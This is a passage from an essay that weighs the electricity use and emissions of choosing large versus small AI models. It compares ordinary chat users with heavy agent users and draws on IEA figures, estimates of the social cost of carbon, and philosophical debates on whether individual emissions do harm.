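Masley's practical worry is that people will make only so many changes for the climate, and a campaign about chatbot prompts uses up attention that could go to electric cars, flights or clean power. Masley compares three people's efforts over a year. One serves on a 500-member committee that keeps a nuclear plant open for ten more years, and each member's share of the avoided CO2 is 70,000 tonnes. Another goes vegan and saves 0.4 tonnes. The third stops sending 2,000 ChatGPT prompts a day and saves 0.2 tonnes. The comparison favours the committee by assuming that the campaign succeeds and that the plant would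 otherwise have closed. But even with a small chance of success, the committee member's expected savings would be far larger than the other two.

The proportion argument works well for user A. If a billion people each asked 20 questions a day and all switched from a large model to a small one, they would save about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, according to Ritchie's account of the IEA's figures, so the saving would be a little over 1 percent of their use and a far smaller share of the world's electricity.

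The same argument leads to a different conclusion for user C, whose share isn't tiny. By Wickham's published estimate, one programmer who uses agents heavily consumes as much electricity in a year as a thousand people asking ordinary questions like user A. Seventy million such programmers would use as much in a year as all AI-focused data centres did in 2025.

Masley also argues that chatting can hardly raise a person's emissions much, because reading takes time. A thousand short responses would take six and a half hours to read and add only about 1 percent to the reader's emissions that day. Agents remove this limit because they can work unattended, and the programmer reads only a small part of what passes through the model. User C's corrected 590 kg equals about 5,800 prompts a day for a year at Masley's figure of 0.28 grams per prompt, which includes training and hardware.

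In the 2026 article, Ritchie makes the exception explicit and calls the footprint of heavy agent users "not so negligible". Their 2.4 kWh a day is about 7 percent of the average American's electricity use, including that person's share of the electricity used by industry and services. Masley's case is also about chatbots, and *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* advises against generating video with AI because it takes much more energy.

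### Total demand, and what drives it

People who worry about AI's electricity use often start from the total, which is growing fast. Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their demand rose by 17 percent that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. The agency's November outlook puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

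AI accounts for much of this growth. Electricity use at AI-focused centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, to about 155 TWh, and the IEA expects it to triple to about 465 TWh in 2030. At the world's average carbon intensity, 155 TWh causes about 67 million tonnes of emissions, or 0.16 percent of the 2024 global total. Masley's figure of 0.07 percent is therefore out of date. Part of the difference comes from counting AI's share of data centres differently, and the rest comes from growth.

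These are still small parts of the world's emissions. The IEA projects that all data centres together will cause about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, around 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions. The strain is much greater in some places. Data centres take more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity, and Ritchie notes that they could cause up to half of the growth in American electricity demand over five years.

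But the totals are a poor guide to user A's energy use, because ordinary questions are a small part of them. The IEA considers a hypothetical 10 billion text queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and allows a generous 1 Wh for each. These queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, about 2 percent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Companies don't publish where the rest goes. Ritchie suggests several possibilities, including training, video, AI summaries in search results, advertising, and AI built into office software.

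Agents probably account for a growing share of AI's energy use. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the IEA, Kauf (2026) argues that the projected growth depends on new kinds of use such as agents, because generating plain text takes too little energy to explain it. The electricity data centres use today could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. Growing demand is therefore a reason to look at heavy agent use, but only a weak reason to worry about which model answers an email.

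### When cheaper answers lead to more of them

Switching to a smaller model saves less energy than expected if the user then uses it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a switch should save 100 kWh but extra use consumes 30, the rebound is 30 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, the more efficient choice raises total consumption. This is called the Jevons paradox, after an economist who observed it with coal in the nineteenth century.

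For user A the rebound is unlikely to matter. The small model uses a tenth of the energy per question, so user A would have to ask 200 questions a day instead of 20 to cancel the saving. Few people have that many questions or enough time to read that many answers.

User C could lose the whole saving much more easily. Suppose a programmer who spends a fixed monthly budget on tokens moves to a model at a fifth of the price. The same budget now buys five times as many tokens, enough to run more agents at once or let each one make more attempts. If energy use is proportional to price, the programmer's emissions stay the same. Subscribers may feel even less restraint, because extra tokens cost them nothing until they reach the plan's limit.

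The figures for the whole industry are consistent with a large rebound but don't prove one. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use at AI-focused centres still rose by half in 2025. If both figures applied to the same work, those centres did about 15 times as much as the year before. Some of that growth happened because answers became cheaper, and some would have happened anyway as models improved and more people tried them, but the IEA doesn't separate the two.

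A shortage of chips can also cancel the electricity saving from using a smaller model. When demand exceeds what the data centres can handle, the capacity one programmer frees goes to another customer, and the servers stay just as busy. Ritchie points out that the IEA's highest and lowest scenarios for 2030 are both within about 100 TWh of the central one, because companies have already committed to much of the construction and supply bottlenecks limit the rest. Choosing smaller models today may therefore affect electricity use mainly by influencing what companies build in the 2030s.

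### Which choices compare with other household choices

User A's choice of model affects emissions less than almost anything household climate advice covers. Masley lists everyday activities that each emit more than 28 grams, including a one-minute hot shower, ten minutes of air conditioning and leaving eight LED bulbs on for an hour. Taking a minute off one hot shower every two weeks would save more emissions in a year than user A saves by giving up the large model.

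User B's choice is closer to a minor household habit. Skipping the long reasoning, or using a small model that reasons no longer than the large one, saves about 9 kg a year. Running one fewer dryer load a month would save as much electricity. Someone who hangs up the laundry to save energy could sensibly turn down the reasoning setting as well, though neither would make much difference to a footprint of several tonnes.

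Not everyone who uses agents uses as much energy as user C. A person who gives an agent one 50-step task each working day uses about 10 kWh a year, less than user B. The choice of model becomes comparable to large household decisions only when agents run for much of the day.

If user C's agents cause between 200 and 600 kg a year, a model that needs a tenth of the energy would save between 180 and 540 kg. The upper end is more than Masley's figure for a year of eating vegan and close to the average for one of Wickham's flights. Even the lower end is more than 250 times what user A saves. User C gets the full saving only if the small model finishes the same work in about as many tokens and user C doesn't then run more agents.

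## Whether a few grams of emissions do harm

Using the small model for all of user A's questions saves about 0.7 kg of CO2e a year, and using it for one email saves a fraction of a gram. According to the inefficacy objection, emissions this small make no difference to anyone, so nobody has a duty to avoid them. Philosophers have argued about this for twenty years, usually with the example of a car.

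### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines someone who goes for a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of fuel. The driver could take an efficient car but prefers the powerful one. A user who has the largest model write the boiler email, when a small one would do, makes a very similar choice. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments have a duty to deal with climate change, but he finds no defensible moral principle that forbids the drive.

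The main reason is that the drive harms nobody. Climate change will happen whether or not this driver goes out, and the drive would do no damage if billions of other people weren't burning fuel too. People can sometimes share in causing a harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in helps to cause the death. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the drive is different because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while the Sunday driver intends no harm and does what millions of others do. The drive is more like pouring a jug of water into a river that is already flooding a town downstream.

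Intention can't be the whole explanation. As course notes on *It's Not My Fault* point out, someone who joined the pushing to get exercise, knowing about the passenger, would also be responsible for the death. The cases also differ because nobody knows how much CO2 it takes to cause a particular flood, whereas anyone at the cliff can see that five people are enough.

Sinnott-Armstrong also rejects the principle that it is wrong to join a group whose members together do harm. He argues that if everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, one more conversation isn't wrong, because it changes nothing. He also argues that a government's duties don't pass to its citizens. If the government ought to repair a bridge and doesn't, no citizen has to fill in even one crack.

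This still leaves room to criticise the driver. Staying at home may be morally better, and citizens have a duty to press their governments to act. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends the same position and stresses that it "may well be optimal or virtuous to refrain" (quoted in Improbable Research, *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018). On this view, the small model may be the better choice for an email, but a user who picks the large one does nothing wrong.

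A 40-kilometre drive of this kind emits about 14.1 kg of CO2e, twenty times what user A could save in a year. If the drive does no harm, neither does user A's choice of model. User C, the programmer who runs agents all day, could save 180 to 540 kg a year, as much as 13 to 38 such drives emit.

### A small chance of a large harm

The most common reply accepts that the drive probably harms nobody. The philosophers John Broome, Avram Hiller and John Nolt each supplied part of it, and Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, brings the parts together. It goes like this:

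1. People often can't know what an act will lead to, so they should judge it by its expected harm. Speeding down a residential street is wrong even on days when no child runs out.
2. Humanity's emissions together do enormous harm, through floods, heatwaves, droughts and disease.
3. Much of this harm comes at thresholds. In Broome's example, a storm does damage only if the water rises above the flood defences, and nobody knows whose emissions will take it over the top.
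4. As far as anyone can tell, every gram is as likely as any other to do this. The chance that an emission does harm is therefore proportional to its size.
5. The expected harm of an emission is therefore the total expected harm multiplied by that emission's share of the total.
6. Nolt estimates that an average American's lifetime emissions, about 1,840 tonnes, will kill or seriously harm one or two people. Hiller takes the lower figure and a life of 80 years. The drive's 14.1 kg then costs someone 5.4 hours of life.
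7. A pleasant drive isn't worth ruining a stranger's afternoon. The driver ought to stay at home unless there is a weightier reason to go, such as taking someone to hospital.

Broome argues in *Against Denialism* that one person's emissions may or may not do actual harm, but they certainly do expected harm.

The numbers in step 6 are the weakest part. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, points out that Nolt assumes that the emissions of people now alive will kill or seriously harm 4 percent of the world's population. Cullity starts instead from an estimate of 300,000 climate deaths a year in 2010. Projecting this to 1.8 degrees of warming gives 540,000 deaths a year, or 540 million if that rate continues for a thousand years. A person in a high-emitting country accounts for about one two-billionth of the total, so their lifetime emissions cause about a quarter of a death, along with about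 290 cases in which someone needs emergency help or loses much of their livelihood. At 16 or 17 tonnes a year for 80 years, that is about one death per 4,900 tonnes.

Cullity considers this a lower bound, partly because the 2010 estimate leaves out many kinds of climate harm. But the calculation also includes deaths from warming that earlier generations caused, which makes the result too high.

Broome's own estimate is lower still. In *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021), he tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if its response is moderately strong. If these figures cover the same 1,840 tonnes, the Sunday drive shortens someone's life by about 26 minutes in the first case and two minutes in the second. A driver who would never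 ruin a stranger's afternoon for fun might reasonably judge a loss of two minutes differently.

### Would the harm happen anyway?

In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson accepts that one person's emissions may play some part in causing harm but denies that people have a duty to make burdensome cuts. In the paper's example, an asteroid will destroy the Earth unless everyone travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it, and hardly anyone is going. Each person who goes delays the end by only a thousandth of a second, so nobody has to give up their last days with their family for that. Budolfson thinks burdensome cuts in personal emissions are just as futile while most other people make none.

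Budolfson also objects to the reasoning about thresholds. If one person's emissions pushed the climate past a tipping point this week, other people's emissions would have done so at almost the same moment anyway.

Cullity answers by looking at the final amount of warming. Global temperature might peak at 2 degrees above the pre-industrial level or at 5, and the higher peak would do much more harm. If we divide the rise from 2 to 5 degrees into steps of a billionth of a degree, some of those steps must add harm, because otherwise both peaks would be equally harmful. One person's restraint might lower the peak by about one such step, and nobody can know in advance whether that step is a harmful one.

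This works for emissions that add to the final total. It works less well if the coal or gas that one person saves is burned ten years later. In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, Hiller replies that slower warming gives people and other species more time to adapt, and that nobody can be sure others will cancel out the saving. Both points are reasonable, but they may justify counting only part of the harm.

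Budolfson also objects that this way of thinking would condemn far too much. Boiling a kettle every day or putting a boat in the sea affects air temperature or sea level about as much as one person's emissions do, and nobody thinks it wrong to make tea. But a kettle's heat soon escapes and a boat displaces water only while it is in the sea, whereas about a fifth of emitted CO2 stays in the air for many thousands of years, according to a report Budolfson quotes. Even if the risks were equal, the expected harm would be only a very slight reason against making tea, and the pleasure of drinking it would easily outweigh that.

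Budolfson's conclusion also covers only emissions that people can't avoid without giving up something important, and it explicitly excludes wasteful ones. It might therefore apply to user C if the small model kept breaking the code, but not to someone who picks the large model for an email that the small one would write just as well.

### Can the harm be divided into grams?

Economists also divide climate damage by emissions to calculate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne. One economic model compares two futures that differ by a billion tonnes of emissions, then divides the difference in damage by a billion. In *The focus on emissions*, Broome calls the social cost of carbon "an average figure: an expected value".

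Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, argues that using this average assumes the point in dispute. Someone who denies that a single drive does harm can accept that a billion tonnes of emissions do great harm and still deny that each gram does a share of it. According to Bakshi, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong think climate change may be an emergent property, one that a huge quantity of gas has but its individual molecules lack.

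A billion tonnes of emissions is made up of grams, so if no gram added any expected harm, the total wouldn't either. Even if a harm emerges only once enough gas has built up, people who don't know where that point is must give each gram some chance of reaching it. Emissions can do more harm at some levels of warming than at others, but this hardly affects the choice between two models, because the difference in their emissions is tiny compared with the changes in the total that would matter.

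Bakshi also argues that Broome's reasoning would make it wrong to take an unnecessary breath, since a person breathes out about a kilogram of CO2 a day. The usual answer is that plants recently took this carbon out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing overall. Bakshi says Broome can't give this answer because only expected harm matters on Broome's view. This seems mistaken. Breathing has almost no expected harm because it adds almost nothing to the total.

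Bakshi's objection about chaotic weather is better. Broome argues that one Sunday drive will change the weather completely within a few decades, so that different storms kill different people. But staying at home also changes the weather, and so does planting a tree to offset the drive. Chaos alone therefore can't show that the drive is worse than staying at home. The drive is worse because it slightly warms the climate, which makes dangerous weather a little more common.

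The philosopher Bernward Gesang suggests there may be no fact about what one small emission would do. Nye replies that a rough range of probabilities is enough. Suppose a drive has between a one-in-ten-million and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood that takes 100 lives, each of 80 years. The expected loss is between 7 and 70 hours of life. (Nye writes days, but the calculation gives hours.) If the drive isn't worth the loss of even seven hours of someone's life, the driver doesn't need an exact probability.

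Julia Nefsky's objection concerns harms with vague boundaries. In a case she takes from Derek Parfit, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases an electric current to a thousand victims. No victim notices any single increase, but the increases together cause agony. Nefsky argues that there may be no fact about whether a victim feels worse after one press. If so, that press doesn't clearly have even a small chance of doing harm.

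Nye accepts that the boundaries may be vague but argues that this doesn't change the result. Each way of making them precise divides the full harm, H, among the thousand presses. One might put all of H on the 500th press, while another might spread it evenly. A torturer who is equally likely to be at any point in the series causes an expected harm of H/1,000 to each victim, whichever division is right. With a thousand victims, the expected harm adds up to H, which is as bad as torturing one person from start to finish.

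This answer depends on people not knowing their place in the series. A torturer who knows that exactly 999 others will press is certain to cause the last increase, so Nefsky's question about that one increase applies again. People who emit CO2 know much less than this torturer, since they don't know how much everyone else will emit or which amounts are harmful.

Budolfson denies that imperceptible harms simply add up. Suppose 10,000 men are each about to suffer an hour of torture at 9,999 on a dial, and none of them can feel the difference a single step makes. It would be better to turn every dial up one step than to put another man through an hour at 9,999, even though turning up the dials adds 10,000 units of pain rather than 9,999. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle much about the climate, because deaths and flooded homes are perceptible, and the expected harm of an emission consists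 largely of tiny chances of such harms.

### How much responsibility does the user bear?

Cullity raises a different doubt, about how much an expected harm can require of a person. Loud noise makes aggressive people slightly more likely to attack someone, so a noisy neighbour has some small chance of setting off an assault. But the attacker would bear most of the responsibility, and this limits the expense to which others can reasonably ask the neighbour to go. Governments that fail to act on climate change bear much of the responsibility for it, and so do the people who keep others too poor to protect themselves from floods and disease. After taking this into account, Cullity finds the case against one person's emissions inconclusive if it rests on their expected harm alone. (Cullity does defend a duty to offset them, as part of what many people are doing together.)

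With AI, still more people share the responsibility. The companies choose the chips, the sites and the source of power, and they decide which model a user gets by default. The user is still partly responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that runs out as others take their share. But it is less reasonable to demand a large sacrifice from the user when others share the responsibility. This hardly matters for the boiler email, since the user loses nothing by choosing the small model, but it matters more for user C, whose work may suffer.

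### One request and the next order of chips

A request makes a running chip draw a little more power straight away. It also adds to the demand that companies consider when they decide how many chips to buy. Companies can only buy whole servers, so one request will almost never change an order.

Nye describes the same pattern in the sale of chickens. Suppose farms breed N more chickens each time customers buy N more. One purchase has a 1/N chance of leading to N extra chickens, so its expected effect is

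(1/N) × N = 1 chicken.

The same calculation works for chips. The server in Wickham's estimate handles 93 billion tokens a month. Suppose a company adds one such server each time monthly demand grows by that amount. User C's agents process almost a billion tokens a month, so there is about a 1 percent chance that they cause the company to add a server. In expectation, user C adds about a hundredth of a server. User A's 20 answers a day, at 300 tokens each, have about a one-in-500,000 chance of causing the same addition. If the company bought servers a thousand at a time, each user's expected addition would stay the same, because the chance of causing an order would be a thousand times smaller and the order a thousand times larger.

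Budolfson warns against assuming that one act has the average effect of all acts of its kind, which he calls the Average Effects Fallacy. Suppose hundreds of people leaving a stadium are crossing the road in front of an ambulance. Each person who crosses delays the ambulance on average, but if one of them waited, it still couldn't get through. Budolfson makes a similar objection to the claim that giving up a pound of beef saves the water used to produce it.

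The average is the best starting point for someone choosing a model, because they can't tell how close the company is to its next order, whereas the pedestrian can see the crowd. The average would mislead a user who knew that the company was nowhere near that order.

The expected effect of one choice may still be smaller than average, because other customers may take up the capacity that user C frees, especially if lower demand pushes prices down. If they take up half of it, the expected saving is halved. During a long shortage of chips, the saving could be close to zero until companies change their orders. Ignoring this effect biases the figures below upward, while using the grid's average carbon intensity instead of the higher rate for extra demand biases them downward.

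### What the users' choices cost other people

Official American values for the social cost of carbon have ranged from $42 to $190 a tonne, as The Daily Climate reports in *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. Under President Trump, the government has told agencies to leave climate damage out of their analyses unless the law requires them to count it. When the EPA proposed repealing limits on power plants' emissions in June 2025, it put no money value on the resulting damage (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026, President Trump also revoked the official finding that greenhouse gases threaten health, which was the basis of federal climate policy (Tandon, Keating and colleagues 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The $190 figure therefore has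 little official standing in the United States now, but it is still a useful estimate because a change in policy doesn't alter how much damage a tonne does.

Economists disagree widely about the right value. *Meta-emulation* (2025) draws on a database of 14,152 estimates from 446 papers. Those estimates are per tonne of carbon, so dividing them by about 3.67 converts them to values per tonne of CO2.

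Estimates of the harm depend heavily on how much they discount later damage. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. Some of that reduction reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, but some models also count harm for less simply because it comes later. The rates models use for this second kind of discounting cluster around 0, 1, 1.5 and 3 percent.

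The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that about 4,400 tonnes of CO2 cause one extra death if the world does little to cut emissions. That is close to the 4,900 tonnes implied by Cullity's calculation, though the methods are very different.

The table applies these figures to the emissions each user would avoid in a year by choosing the small model. The last column uses Broome's estimates for a moderately strong and a very weak response to climate change.

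| User | CO2e saved per year | Damage avoided, at $190 a tonne | Expected deaths avoided, at one per 4,400 tonnes | Expected loss of life avoided, from Broome's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary questions | 0.7 kg | 13 cents | 1 in 6.3 million | 6 to 80 seconds |
| B, long reasoning | 9 kg | $1.70 | 1 in 490,000 | 1 to 17 minutes |
| C, agents all day | 180–540 kg | $34–$103 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 8,100 | 26 minutes to 17 hours |

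User A's 13 cents of climate damage is the total for a year's 7,300 questions. If user A values their time at $20 an hour, 24 seconds of it is worth about the same amount. If the large model saves them even half a minute over the year, that benefit is worth more than the climate damage. For the boiler email, the damage is about three thousandths of a cent.

User C's $34 to $103 comes to 14 to 41 cents per working day. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, a larger model that saves half a minute a day saves 50 cents' worth of time, which is more than the top of that range.

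These comparisons treat a dollar of harm to someone else as no worse than a dollar of inconvenience to the user. They also depend on the value of a life assumed in the $190 estimate. At $190 a tonne, the total damage from 4,400 tonnes is $836,000, including the death. American agencies usually value saving one American life at $10 million or more. Estimates of the social cost of carbon tend to be lower because they usually use lower values for deaths in poor countries and discount future deaths.

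If every death counted as $10 million, wherever and whenever it happened, the deaths alone would cost about $2,300 a tonne. User A's saving would then be worth $1.60 a year, which is still trivial. User C's would be worth between $410 and $1,230 a year, or up to $5 per working day. A large model would still be worth that if it saved user C an hour a day, but not if user C used it only out of habit. Most people would also want a good reason before taking a one-in-8,000 chance each year of causing someone's death.

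### Forty cents for one query

Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, reaches a far higher figure of about 40 cents for a single complex query. The query involves 30,000 tokens, as when an agent reads a file and writes a short piece of code. Kron uses GPT-4, an old model that allegedly had 220 billion active parameters, and assumes 1,000 grams of CO2e for every 10^18 operations. The calculation has three steps:

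- 2 × 220 billion × 30,000 = 1.3 × 10^16 operations
- 1.3 × 10^16 operations × 1,000 grams per 10^18 operations = 13 grams of CO2e
- 13 grams × $27,000 per tonne = 36 cents

Kron's emissions estimate is high but plausible. Epoch AI's method also gives about 1,000 grams per 10^18 operations on the average American grid. Actual emissions are probably lower, mainly because Kron counts every token alike, even though reading a file takes much less energy per token than writing an answer. A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would also need about half as many operations.

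The price of $27,000 a tonne is unusual, at 140 times the highest American value. It comes from a 2020 study by Archer and colleagues, who estimated the damage from fossil carbon over a million years at $100,000 per tonne of carbon, or about $27,000 per tonne of CO2. For each future year, they multiplied the share of the world's output lost to climate change by the value of today's output, then added up the results. A dollar of damage in the year 500,000 therefore counts as much as a dollar of damage tomorrow.

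The table shows how much the cost of the query depends on each assumption.

| Assumption | Cost of the query |
|---|---|
| Kron's main case | 36 cents |
| 1,000 tokens instead of 30,000 | 1.2 cents |
| 100,000 tokens | $1.20 |
| $10,000 per tonne of carbon, the low end of Archer and colleagues' range | 3.6 cents |
| $750,000 per tonne of carbon, the high end | $2.70 |
| $190 per tonne of CO2 | 0.25 cents |

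Kron also miscalculates each query's share of the training emissions. Dividing 10,000 tonnes by 1.4 trillion queries gives 0.007 grams, but Kron reports 0.000007 grams. Kron did the division in kilograms and labelled the result as grams, which makes it a thousand times too small. The correct share is still under 0.1 percent of the complex query's 13 grams, so the 36 cents hardly changes. It is almost 2 percent of the 0.44 grams Kron gives for a simple query of 1,000 tokens.

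There is a good argument for counting distant harm in full, since a death in a thousand years is as bad as a death today. Cullity also counts harm over a thousand years, and doesn't reduce it to allow for the chance that later generations might remove the CO2, because someone who creates a danger can't excuse it by saying that others may clean it up. But besides this moral principle, the estimate of $27,000 depends on a forecast that people will go on suffering the damage for hundreds of thousands of years without finding an affordable way to stop it. If they could remove a tonne of CO2 for, say, $500, a tonne emitted today would cost them little more than that from then on.

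Even at $27,000 a tonne, the choice of model matters no more relative to other choices. User A's yearly saving would be worth $19, but a 14.1 kg Sunday drive would cost $380. User C's saving would be worth between $4,900 and $14,600, but a flight that emits one tonne would cost $27,000. Kron also concludes that one person's AI use is small compared with everyday activities such as heating and commuting.

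## Reasons against waste that do not depend on measurable harm

Cullity (2015), in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, argues that an act with no harmful effect of its own can still be wrong because of how it relates to what other people are doing together. One example is sneaking into a theatre without paying, which may harm nobody but which most people think is wrong. If emissions are like this, user A can't justify using the large model just by pointing out that it causes only about 13 cents' worth of extra climate damage a year.

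### Doing a fair share

The theatregoer acts unfairly because the show depends on other people paying. Cullity gives a second example, in which eight people on a beach could save a drowning swimmer by rowing a lifeboat together. If one stays behind, the other seven still save the swimmer by rowing a little harder, but the one who stayed either doesn't care whether the swimmer lives or is unfairly leaving the work to others. On this view, if people ought to cut emissions together, each ought to do their part, and a user who could easily use a smaller model should do so.

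The main objection is that the world's population isn't acting together to cut emissions by enough, so there is no joint effort that the user is failing to join. Cullity compares cutting one's own emissions in this situation to sitting alone in a lifeboat and rowing in a circle. Littering is different, because many people already follow the rule against it and everyone gets cleaner streets as a result.

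Perhaps the user should join a smaller effort instead. Many people do limit their emissions out of concern for the climate, and together they may save lives. Cullity thinks this is the strongest argument of its kind, and compares the effort to a long human chain that passes rubble along to free a trapped person. One more pair of hands makes no significant difference, but a bystander who refuses to help is being unfair. A larger group also doesn't reduce what each member owes. If a lone swimmer ought to go to the limit of their safe strength to save someone, so should each of twenty swimmers working in relays.

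Fairness could therefore require more of user A than the expected harm of A's own emissions does. But Cullity can't show that the argument succeeds, because it is unclear how to weigh the lives the group saves against the burden on each member, or how much it matters that the link between emissions and deaths is indirect. Other versions of the argument are weaker. High emitters in rich countries probably gain less from other people's restraint than they would lose by cutting their own emissions, so they aren't free riders like the theatregoer. Using less electricity sends no political signal, since governments don't treat it as an opinion on climate policy.

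Schwenkenbecher (2012), in *Is there an obligation to reduce one's individual carbon footprint?*, meets a similar obstacle when setting out the conditions under which people have a duty to contribute to a result that nobody can achieve alone. They must be able to do something that would bring about a very good result if enough others did the same. They must know that enough others probably will. There must also be no comparable action that would promote the result better without unreasonable sacrifice. Most people can cut their emissions, but they have little reason to believe that enough others will, and campaigning for new laws may well achieve more.

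Schwenkenbecher still thinks people have some duty to cut their emissions, partly because their example influences others. Neighbours notice someone who cycles to work every day, but hardly anyone can see which model wrote user A's email to a landlord, so this reason is weak for A. It is stronger for user C, whose colleagues may copy how C sets up coding agents.

There is no established practice of using small models, so a user who picks a large one isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint. A local agreement could change that. Suppose twenty programmers agree to use a small model for routine changes so that their team meets an emissions target. One of them secretly uses the largest model for everything, and the team meets its target only because the other nineteen keep to the agreement. That programmer is being unfair to the others even if the extra emissions do no detectable harm.

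The philosopher Christian Baatz uses "fair share" in another sense, to mean a person's share of the CO2 that can still be emitted before warming becomes dangerous. People in rich countries already emit far more than an equal share. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong deny that exceeding a fair share makes a joyride wrong. Even if they are mistaken, such a share limits a person's total emissions and leaves them free to decide how to stay within it. Someone within their share may use 0.7 kg of it on the large model, while someone who exceeds it by several tonnes would do better to start by cutting larger sources of emissions.

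### Belonging to a group that does harm

The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps argues that people can share responsibility for a harm even if they have never organised themselves into a group. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, sets out Cripps's three conditions:

- People's acts together cause serious harm, and they could have foreseen this.
- They could also have foreseen that enough others would act in the same way.
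- They could have avoided those acts at less than a comparable cost to themselves.

A person joins the group responsible for climate change by emitting so much that climate change would get worse if everyone emitted the same amount.

Cripps concludes that members should mainly work towards collective action. If a dam has burst above a town, bystanders do more good by organising to repair it than by each pulling one person out of the water. Placani replies that emitters aren't bystanders, because they are tearing pieces off the dam, so their first duty is to stop.

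Placani imagines a subway car in which ten strangers each hold a strap. Without their knowledge, the straps tighten a rope around someone's neck. Each strap adds too little pressure to notice, but together they are strangling the victim. Once the passengers see what is happening, they should let go if they can, and Placani thinks the same would be true of a billion passengers. Likewise, emitters who know what their emissions do should leave the group by cutting the emissions they can reasonably avoid.

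The number of passengers may matter. When one of ten lets go, the pressure falls by about a tenth, and the others may follow within seconds. If a billion people hold straps and nearly all keep holding, one person who lets go does the victim no detectable good. Those who raise the inefficacy objection dispute that this person must still let go, even at the risk of a bad fall. Cullity asks defenders of arguments like the strap example to explain why knowingly doing what many others do should be wrong merely because all those acts together cause harm.

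The account also has less bearing on model choice than it first appears to. User A's questions cause about 0.8 kg of emissions a year with the large model. If all eight billion people asked as many, they would emit about 6 million tonnes, or 0.015 percent of the world's CO2 emissions. Chatting with a model is not enough to put someone in Cripps's group. User A probably belongs to it because of heating, food and travel. Unlike a subway passenger who leaves the group by letting go of a strap, user A would remain in it after switching to the small model and would only contribute slightly less.

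Placani would still ask user A to loosen it. The duty covers luxury emissions, those that nobody needs for their basic rights or perhaps for a decent life. It grows as cleaner alternatives become affordable. Using the large model for the boiler email is a luxury if the small one writes it just as well. Much of what user C does with the model is harder to classify because C earns a living from it, but running the largest model on trivial jobs is a luxury for C too.

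### Complicity with an AI company

People can also do wrong by taking part in someone else's wrongdoing. In one of Cullity's cases, a gang drags a man into a building to beat him, and someone agrees to guard the door. The police never come, so the guard changes nothing, but the victim can fairly ask why the guard joined the attack. The partners in a business that carelessly poisons a water supply are similarly accountable, although they never meant to hurt anyone. A person who runs along with a rioting crowd and enjoys the excitement is accountable too, even without breaking a window.

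Cullity denies that ordinary emitters are like any of these people. A gang and a business are organised groups that act on plans, whereas no organisation coordinates the world's emissions. The person in the crowd sides with the destruction, but someone who heats a house or drives to work doesn't side with climate change.

AI differs from driving in this respect, because companies plan the data centres and decide whether to run them on gas. If a company acts recklessly, its customers could be complicit with an organised group. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether it is wrong to shop at a supermarket that buys meat from cruel factory farms, when one purchase seems to change nothing. A chatbot subscriber is in much the same position, paying the company without helping to direct it or sharing its aims. The subscriber is less like the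 lookout than like someone who buys a drink in a bar the gang owns.

Even if paying the company is wrong, choosing its small model hardly helps a subscriber avoid that wrong, because the monthly fee is the same whichever model they pick. Complicity is a better reason to change companies, or to stop using AI, than to choose a smaller model. But someone who pays per token, as user C might, gives the company less money by choosing the small one.

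*Against Vibes Part 2*, a personal blog post by Bowman, also traces the wrong to the industry. Bowman rejects the claim that electricity use alone makes it wrong to use AI, but thinks it wrong to increase the power of companies that take scarce water from others or install polluting generators. Bowman thinks people do this mainly by promoting AI uncritically, and doubts that using or paying for it contributes at all, since investors supply most of the money and the industry would keep its power even if everyone boycotted it. This argument about investors seems mistaken, because they invest only if they expect customers later.

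### Temperance and waste

Environmental virtues are traits such as temperance, which means using no more than one has good reason to. The philosopher Ronald Sandler argues that such traits explain why it is wrong to drop litter or burn fuel for fun, even when one person's act makes no difference. *Don't Join the Joyride* argues that people are required not to go joyriding, and suggests that emitting heavily may conflict with a virtue people are obliged to have.

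In *Why My Students Shouldn't Use AI*, Burkett (2025), a philosophy teacher who bans AI in class, calls much of its use frivolous, such as planning holidays and drafting social media posts. For more serious tasks, such as writing emails, Burkett says there are far less harmful alternatives. The article relies on dated evidence, such as the claim that an AI answer can cause almost fifty times the emissions of a search. But its reasoning about less harmful alternatives applies well to model choice. If a small model does a task as well as one that uses ten times the energy, using the larger one wastes electricity even if the task is important.

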